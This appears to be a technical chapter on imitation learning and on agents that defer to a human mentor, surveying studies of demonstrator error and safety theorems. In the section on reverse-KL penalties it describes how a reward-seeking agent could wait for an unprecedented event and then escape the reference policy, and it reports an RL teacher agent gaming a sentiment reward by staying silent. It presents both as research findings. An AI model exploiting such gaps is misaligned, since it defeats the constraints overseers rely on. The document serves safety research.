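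The exception was a pair of short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people answer 10. Across all levels of payment, 39% of answers to the two puzzles were correct. About 50% were the same intuitive mistake, so an imitator that gave the most likely answer would be wrong.

The larger bonus raised the share of correct answers to these puzzles from 38% to about 48%. If the intuitive mistake made up the same proportion of wrong answers as before, it fell from about 51% to 43% of all answers, and the correct answer became the most common one. A modest gain in accuracy can thus change whether an imitator learns the mistake or the correct answer, but the larger bonus produced such a gain in only one type of task.

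Both results count against relying on high stakes to make demonstrators more accurate, although the two studies measured different things. People under pressure in the Indian games may have failed in many different ways, and averaging could remove some of those failures, while people in Nairobi kept making known, shared mistakes. Neither study involved professionals who train for high-stakes work, and the stakes were money participants could gain, not harm they could cause, so the findings may not apply to surgeons or pilots.

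The Nairobi experiment also offers some evidence on novelty. Students had to decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Fourteen percent chose the right cards when the rule was that every card with an even number is green on the other side, compared with 57% when the rule was that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 18. The logic is identical and the same students answered both versions in random order, so the difference comes from the setting. Familiarity may not be the only cause, because the drinking rule may also prompt people to look for someone breaking it.

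The students did not seem to notice how often they were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 7, their average confidence was 6.2 for both the card problems and the short puzzles. Asking demonstrators which situations they find hard may therefore miss the ones where they share a mistake.

### From easy cases to hard ones

If demonstrators are reliable only in easy situations, a developer could train the imitator only on those and hope that it generalizes to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tried this in 2023 with chess puzzles, whose ratings reflect how difficult people find them. They fine-tuned language models on the correct first moves of puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300, then tested the models on puzzles of every level.

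Training on easy puzzles improved average accuracy, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well above the training range. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes slightly worse, even though they had no wrong demonstrations to copy. Removing unreliable demonstrations may therefore keep an imitator from learning a shared error but not teach it the right action. The same team also tried keeping only the 5–20% of labels in each class that a weak supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not once 70–80% were.

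Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ran a finer comparison on six benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

where θ is a model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. The researchers divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group by imitating correct answers, and tested it on the other nine.

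Training usually helped most on questions about as hard as the training questions. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the original. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, models trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on the next-easiest groups but got worse quickly in the harder half. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either, so ordinary situations still need testing even when a model does well in difficult ones. There were exceptions, such as one family of models that generalised moderately well on school arithmetic, and the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters.

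Kordi and colleagues also found that questions people consider hard are often not hard for models. School grade, expert ratings and question length had little or no consistent relation to the models' difficulty scores. A developer therefore needs to test separately where demonstrators tend to go wrong and where the imitator does.

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems improved performance on longer versions of the same problems with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning applied to a language model. The most successful method was a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. But reinforcement learning on easy tasks does not always help. In *Chart-RL* (2026), a model trained on easy chart-reading tasks soon reached about 90% accuracy in training, but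 its scores on two benchmarks fell by a little over 1%. Training on hard tasks, where its accuracy began at about 20%, raised those scores substantially. A developer who leaves out hard situations because the demonstrations there are poor should not assume that the imitator will cope with those situations, even if it is also trained with a reward.

### A test by stratum

A developer can divide situations into groups, called strata, and measure the error in each rather than reporting a single average. The developer should define the strata before looking at the imitator's mistakes, since a grouping chosen afterwards can easily make the results look better or worse than they are. The definitions should use only what is known before the action.

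When testing an imitator of emergency doctors, a developer could count a case as novel if a typical doctor sees its combination of symptoms less than once a year, difficult if later tests often contradict the first diagnosis of such cases, and high-stakes if a missed diagnosis is likely to be fatal. These three yes-or-no criteria give eight strata, and comparing strata that differ in only one criterion shows which of the three is associated with errors. If the developer combined the criteria into a single category of "critical cases", a high error rate there could come from any of them, and each has a different remedy. More practice may help with novelty, for example, but it will not make a missed diagnosis less dangerous.

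The developer should deliberately include more rare situations than would occur by chance. If an error occurs in a proportion p of decisions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. A 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in 1 of 20,000 decisions therefore requires about 60,000 random trials, and even then the developer will typically see it only a few times. Steps within one demonstration are not independent trials. A robot that records 500 steps per attempt produces 60,000 steps in 120 attempts, but those attempts may include only 120 different starting positions.

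Now suppose that this error occurs half the time in a kind of situation that makes up 1 in 10,000 decisions. If the developer can set up that situation directly, five trials give a 97% chance of seeing the error. Measuring its frequency takes more trials, about 100 to tell an error rate of 60% from one of 50%. If 300 trials in a stratum produce no errors, the true rate is probably below 1% by the same rule, but it could easily be 1 in 1,000.

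Strata cover only the situations that someone thought of, so part of the test should still be a random sample. If failures in that sample suggest a new stratum, the developer should estimate its error rate from fresh trials, because counting the cases that revealed it will make the rate look too high.

Each stratum also needs a standard that does not come from the same demonstrators. Tablebases provide one in chess, but for many important tasks nobody can reliably tell whether an answer is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of AI systems that do safety research cannot directly measure how well training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones if they cannot evaluate the hard ones.

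Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that only experts can judge, or research questions whose answers became known only after a model was trained. A developer could apply the first idea by training an imitator on general doctors' answers and checking it against specialists. This would show whether a training method copies the general doctors' shared mistakes, but not whether an imitator of the specialists is right where the specialists themselves are wrong.

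The developer should report the error rate and number of trials for each stratum, along with how often the demonstrators' wrong actions match. A raw total is misleading after oversampling. With 500 ordinary and 500 rare situations, the exact copy from the first example would be wrong in about 305 of 1,000 trials, although its error rate in normal use is 1.6%. The overall rate has to weight each stratum by its share of real decisions. Those shares differ between places and change over time, but with separate figures, a hospital with more unusual patients can work out its own expected error and cost.

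## Deciding when an agent should defer to a mentor

A developer who cannot rely on an imitating agent in rare situations can keep a mentor available. The agent acts alone when it is confident and otherwise asks the mentor to choose the action. Whether this makes the system safer depends on when the agent asks and how well the mentor chooses in those cases.

Two designs each give an exact rule for when the agent should ask the mentor, with proofs of what the rule achieves. Both need far too much computation to run in full on realistic problems, but simpler systems use similar rules, such as asking whenever several trained imitators disagree.

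### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that learns from rewards. It starts with a list of *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any series of actions. It also has a list of *mentor-models*, which are policies that the mentor might be following. Each model has a probability, and the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. At every step, the agent does the following:

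1. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%.
2. For each possible plan, it calculates the expected future reward under every world-model it has kept, on a scale from 0 to 1, and notes the lowest result. This is the plan's *pessimistic value*.
3. It selects the plan with the highest pessimistic value.
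4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what that mentor-model would earn in that world.
5. It asks the mentor if this amount exceeds the selected plan's pessimistic value by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever the selected plan's pessimistic value is zero.

Suppose the agent has three world-models for an unfamiliar plug, with probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. With β at 95%, it keeps the first two. A fast push is worth 0.9 in the first world and 0.2 in the second, while a slow push is worth 0.6 and 0.5. The agent selects the slow push because its worst case is better, although the fast push is better on average. The agent then draws a mentor-model and a world-model at random. If that mentor would earn 0.8 in that world, this is 0.3 more than the slow push's worst case. The agent asks the mentor if this difference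 exceeds a margin drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, which happens with a probability of 15%. The agent ignores the third world-model when planning, so it takes no precautions against a danger that only this model predicts.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's lists include the true world and the mentor's real policy. Under that assumption, they prove that in the long run the agent's plan is worth at least as much as following the mentor from the same point, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. The theorems put no limit on how long either will take.

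The safety guarantee concerns *unprecedented events*, meaning events that have not happened since the agent started. For any such event that a computer can check for quickly enough, the probability that the agent never causes its first occurrence is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true world-model. The proof uses a copy of that model in which all rewards stop forever once the event happens, and c is the copy's initial probability divided by w. Until the event happens, the copy predicts everything as well as the true model does, so the evidence cannot favour the true model over the copy. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the copy on its shortlist, and any plan that causes the event has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent in advance, or even recognise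 that it is dangerous.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1/1,000 and c is 1/100, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999, and a β of 0.95 gives no guarantee at all. Letting the mentor choose every action for a while before the agent takes over can help, because the true world-model usually gains probability during that time.

The guarantee covers only actions that the agent selects itself. If the mentor's action causes the event, the theorem still holds, but the event now has a precedent, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't cause it again. This exception is important because, under the last rule in the list, the agent always defers to the mentor when every available plan might end in disaster. The mentor therefore makes some of the most dangerous decisions.

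A related result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. This does not protect against actions that the mentor sometimes takes by mistake.

But rewards can correct some of the mentor's mistakes. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

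### Copying only what every plausible model allows

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* uses no rewards. It has a list of mentor-models and updates their probabilities only when the mentor acts. At each step, it ranks the models by probability and keeps every model whose probability is at least a small fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator defers to the mentor with the remaining probability.

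| | Action A | Action B | Action C (a mistake) | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mentor-model | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Second mentor-model | 50% | 40% | 10% | |
| Imitator | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The two models assign different probabilities to A and B, so the imitator asks the mentor a fifth of the time. Both models assign a 10% probability to the mentor making the mistake, so the imitator makes it 10% of the time without asking. When the imitator does ask, the mentor also makes the mistake 10% of the time, which adds another 2 percentage points.

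Let p be the mentor's real probability of taking an action and q the probability that the imitator asks the mentor. As long as the imitator keeps the correct mentor-model, its own probability of taking the action cannot exceed p. The mentor's answers add q × p, so the total probability of the action is at most (1 + q) × p. As questions become rare, this total approaches p, and the imitator makes each mistake about as often as the mentor does.

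An imitator that always took the most likely action would never take C. This design instead reproduces even random slips, because its purpose is to make events unfold as they would if the mentor were in charge. If several mentors take turns answering, the imitator learns a mixture of their policies, including each mentor's mistakes in proportion to how often that mentor answers.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, the mentor decides on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the mentor says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or about half a million, possible mentor-models. A client leaves if the recommendations stop looking like the mentor's.

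Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked about 487 questions per run and no client left. Clients make requests in three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked a question on roughly 4% of requests. In one run, after 1,000 steps, the models it had kept assigned one recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%. The imitator used the lowest of these, 11%, although the most probable model assigned 22%.

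The simulation shows that the imitator can copy a mentor while asking few questions. It doesn't show what happens when the mentor misjudges a client, because the simulated mentor always knows what the clients want. If the mentor wrongly believed that one client rarely cared about Michelin stars, the imitator would learn to make the same recommendations as the mentor.

The formal guarantees are also relative to the mentor. They assume that the mentor's real policy is on the list. The probability that the imitator always keeps that policy in its shortlist is then at least 1 − α/w, where w is the policy's initial probability. The theorem about questions limits the expected sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking:

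expected sum of q³ ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

This means that questions must become rarer in the long run, but the limit is very loose. With the travel agency's settings and equal initial probabilities for all the models, the limit is more than 10⁵⁰, while the imitator asked roughly 487 questions.

The main theorem, which bounds the probability that the imitator causes a bad event, also requires that actions have the same effects whoever chooses them. The bound approaches zero as the mentor's probability of causing the event does, but extremely slowly. Even with two possible actions and the smallest constants that the formula could allow, the bound for a run of 1,000 steps is below 100% only if the mentor's probability is below about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. The design is more useful for actions that the mentor would never take. The imitator gives those actions a probability of exactly zero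 as long as it keeps the correct model, but this protection doesn't extend to mistakes that the mentor makes fairly often.

### Harder questions than average

An agent that asks when it is unsure does not send its mentor a random sample of decisions. Suppose a mentor errs in 0.1% of routine situations and 30% of novel ones, and novel situations make up 4% of steps. Suppose also that the agent asks on 5% of steps, and 80% of those involve novel situations.

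| | All steps | Steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Routine situations | 96% | 20% |
| Novel situations | 4% | 80% |
| Mentor's error rate | 1.3% | 24% |

A developer who tested this mentor on randomly chosen decisions would find an error rate of 1.3%, but almost a quarter of the answers that the agent receives are wrong. The agent asks in every novel situation, and the mentor makes nearly all its mistakes in those situations. Even if the agent made no mistakes on the 95% of steps where it doesn't ask, the overall error rate would fall only from 1.30% to 1.20%.

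The figures are invented, but the effect appears whenever the agent's uncertainty and the mentor's mistakes tend to occur in the same situations. The chess and Nairobi studies suggest that people's errors cluster, although the evidence on novelty is limited. If the agent is unsure for reasons that do not affect the mentor, such as a poor camera, the mentor may answer its questions as accurately as any others.

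The effect can also grow over time. A new agent is unsure about almost everything, so its first questions resemble ordinary decisions, and the mentor answers 98.7% of them correctly. As the agent learns the routine situations, it asks mostly about novel ones, and the mentor's accuracy on its questions falls to 76%, although the mentor has not changed. A trial that covers only the first few weeks would miss this decline.

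The two designs respond differently to a mentor who does badly in novel situations. The pessimistic agent estimates how much reward the mentor would earn, so it could in principle learn to ask less often where the mentor does badly. But it has little evidence about novel situations, and it still asks whenever all its own plans have a pessimistic value of zero. The cautious imitator has no information about results, so it asks whenever its mentor-models disagree, however often the mentor is wrong.

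Asking several mentors helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a decision has two options and five mentors each choose wrongly in 30% of novel situations. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. If they all go wrong in the same situations, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, just like a single mentor.

Real mentors probably fall in between. For example, a fifth of novel situations might mislead every mentor, and in the rest each mentor might err independently 12.5% of the time. Each mentor would still be wrong 30% of the time overall, and a majority of five would be wrong about 21% of the time. Adding mentors could not reduce the majority's error rate below 20%.

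### What the mentor must be able to do

Other designs avoid some of these problems by assuming more about the mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) describes an agent that can delegate any action to a mentor, called an advisor. The advisor must never take a catastrophic action, meaning one that permanently reduces the reward available in the long run. The advisor must also have some chance of taking a nearly optimal action in every situation.

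The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis about the world and plans as if it were true. With high probability, it takes a planned action only if the advisor might take it too, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor or rejects the plan. Under these assumptions, the agent can eventually do almost as well as the best possible policy, even if the advisor usually does much worse. The advisor can therefore be slow or clumsy 30% of the time, but must never cause a disaster, because the agent treats the advisor's actions as evidence of what is safe.

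Kosoy says that this requirement is still unrealistic for humans and makes the method unsuitable for preventing catastrophes that the advisor could not already avoid. Kosoy's 2019 paper on the method covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of that paper, *New paper* (2019), also mentions a variant in which the agent can prevent catastrophes that the advisor could not prevent alone, without requiring the advisor to meet the same strict conditions.

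*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) compares the agent with the mentor rather than with the best possible policy. Each action taken has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own.

An agent can have zero regret and still be at high risk of causing a catastrophe. If a mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the mentor has only about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely. An agent that does equally well has no regret, but it has about a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe over those steps. For high-stakes uses, Plaut and colleagues therefore recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that developers should perhaps avoid an application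 if no such mentor exists.

Their agent decides when to ask by comparing the current situation with earlier ones. The comparison relies on an assumption called *local generalisation*, which is that an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one:

difference in safety ≤ L × distance between the situations

where L is a constant. The agent follows a policy that predicts the mentor's actions, but asks if it has no earlier answer that recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. It also asks occasionally at random to improve its predictions.

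This assumption alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues divide the situations into many small sections and let the right action in each section be unrelated to the right action in the others. An agent that asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps never asks about most sections, so it must guess in them. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the total grows until catastrophe is almost certain, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple known class, both the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks can approach zero.

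In this model, the mentor always takes the same action in the same situation, so random slips do not occur. A real mentor's slip could do more harm than usual, because the agent would record the wrong answer and might reuse it in similar situations without asking again.

A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward. In its comparison, the agent and the mentor start from the same place, and each continues from the situations that its own actions create. This is stricter than Cohen and Hutter's comparison, which starts from wherever the agent has ended up. Suppose the first action leads permanently to either "Heaven" or "Hell". An agent that chooses Hell does as well as any mentor could from there, so it passes Cohen and Hutter's test, but it has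 very high regret by the newer paper's measure.

The agent may still need to ask an impractical number of questions. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten numbers and a million steps, that is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constants. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they describe as a major open problem, and they say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

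| Design | Assumed of the mentor | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | The mentor's policy is on the agent's list | The mentor, starting from the agent's current situation |
| Cautious imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | The mentor's policy is on the imitator's list | The mentor in charge throughout |
| Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | Never acts catastrophically and sometimes acts almost optimally | The best possible policy |
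| Asking in unfamiliar situations (Plaut and colleagues) | Has a learnable policy whose actions carry over to similar situations | The mentor, starting from the same place |

A mentor can meet a requirement to act safely without knowing what makes an action safe. Cohen and Hutter raise this as an objection to systems in which a mentor watches the agent and steps in when something looks dangerous. Some disasters require such a complicated series of actions that no person would ever cause them by accident. For the same reason, a person watching an agent carry out those actions might not recognise that they were leading to disaster.

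They answer that the pessimistic agent does not need the mentor to recognise danger, because the agent itself avoids causing unprecedented events. Kosoy's agent also learns from what the advisor does, without asking the advisor to judge its plans. Plaut and colleagues likewise ask the mentor only to demonstrate an action. These answers are good as long as the mentor understands the situation when choosing an action.

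The difficulty returns if the agent asks for help halfway through its own plan. An operator who has always run a machine safely may never have seen it in the state the agent has created, in which case past safety is weak evidence about the operator's next choice. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor has a suitable policy for every possible situation. In practice, the agent could explain its plan when it asks, or hand over only at points where the mentor could take charge from the beginning.

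### When the trusted policy is itself an imitation

Many developers use a less direct form of deference, a reverse-KL penalty that keeps an agent close to a reference policy while it learns from rewards. If the reference were a person who never did anything dangerous, this would be strong protection, because the penalty would be infinite for any action the person would never take. In practice, the reference is usually an imitator trained on people's behaviour.

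*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) shows why substituting an imitator for the operator matters. Suppose an operator never opens a certain valve. An imitator cannot be sure of this from a limited number of recordings, so it gives opening the valve a probability of 0.5%. A policy that also opens the valve 0.5% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the operator. Keeping a policy close to the imitator therefore may not keep it close to the operator, even if the imitator approximates the operator well.

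An agent that seeks reward can also exploit these small probabilities. When the agent takes an action with certainty, and the imitator would take it with probability p, the divergence between them grows by ln(1/p). If the total divergence may not exceed 20, the agent can still take, once, an action that the imitator would take with a probability of only about 1 in 500 million.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program as a model of the trusted person and favours short programs. For each model that fits the recordings, there is another in which the person behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then does whatever earns the most reward. The recordings cannot rule out the second model, because the event has not happened. If the second model's program is 20 bits longer, its probability stays at about a millionth of the first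 model's, however many recordings the imitator has.

An agent can therefore wait for a simple unprecedented event and then follow the second model, which increases the divergence only once, by about 14. More training data helps only by making such events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The divergence penalty is least reliable in novel situations, where the imitator has little evidence about what the trusted person would do.

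To test part of this argument, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They used the language model Mixtral both as the reference policy and to generate the student's replies. They strictly limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral in each conversation.

With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short, silent turns left room for many such replies. Starting this pattern used much of the agent's allowance, but continuing it used little more. With a limit of 10, the agent moved partly towards the same behaviour. In paired comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 rated Mixtral's original version above the agent's 89% of the time with the limit of 20 and 85% with the limit of 10.

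A policy that stays within a divergence of 10 from Mixtral can always produce a type of conversation that Mixtral would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably much further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. Making the conversations longer without raising the limit did not make the silences less frequent. The researchers therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence over a whole conversation, not only the average per token.

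The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It does not show an agent waiting for an unprecedented event and then seeking the maximum reward. The researchers say this was beyond the systems they tested. The theorem describes an ideal imitator that no computer could run.

They propose using the cautious imitator as the reference. As long as the imitator keeps the correct mentor-model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. The agent's divergence from the cautious imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the mentor, so limiting the first also limits the second. Sometimes no action is within the limit, so the agent must be able to stop and ask for help. The paper leaves open how to build a practical version of this imitator for large models.

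Even a perfect version of the penalty would restrain the agent only from doing things that the mentor rarely or never does. If the mentor makes a certain mistake in 30% of novel situations, the agent can make it in every such situation with a penalty of only ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. If the reward favours the mistake, the penalty is unlikely to prevent it.

### Making the answers better

A designer should first measure how accurately the mentor answers the questions that the agent asks. In the example with a 24% error rate, a random sample of 100 questions would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to rule out the mentor's overall rate of 1.3%. The agent would ask that many questions in about 2,000 steps. Checking the mentor's answers again requires an independent standard, and the designer should repeat the measurement as the agent's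 questions change.

Recording what the agent would have done, before the mentor replies, is also useful. If the mentor is wrong on 30% of novel questions and the agent would have been wrong on 20%, asking leads to more mistakes. The designer should also compare how harmful the mistakes are, since the agent's might be much worse.

If the mentor's answers are poor, a second mentor with different information may help more than several with the same training and view. For the emergency doctor who neglects one kind of evidence, the second mentor could be a specialist who starts from the test results. The designer can compare the two mentors' answers on past questions to check whether they make different mistakes.

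When its mentors disagree, an agent can follow neither and take a *holding action*, which does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as stopping the arm while the gripper keeps hold of the nut. Suppose two mentors each choose wrongly between two options in 30% of novel situations, and the agent follows them only when they agree. If their errors are independent, the agent chooses wrongly in the 9% of novel situations where both mentors are wrong and waits in the 42% where they disagree. If the mentors always make the same errors, the agent never waits and is still wrong 30% of the time.

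Waiting can be a mistake. Keeping a patient under observation is reasonable for many symptoms but dangerous during a heart attack. So the designer has to test whether waiting is safe in each kind of situation, and the agent may need a time limit after which it must choose another action.

A pause also gives the mentor more time, but the Nairobi experiment suggests that extra time does not always improve an answer. It is more likely to help if the mentor uses it to get new information, such as another camera view or a blood test. In the example, halving the mentor's error rate in novel situations would reduce the error rate on the agent's questions from 24% to 12%.

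Mentors can also practise rare situations in a simulator, as pilots do with engine failures. The agent's past questions make good exercises because they show where it needs help. Feedback on each exercise should come from an independent standard, and the designer should then test the mentors on questions they have not practised. As the agent learns from the mentors' answers, it will stop asking about some of the practised situations, so its next questions may again be about situations that are new to everyone.
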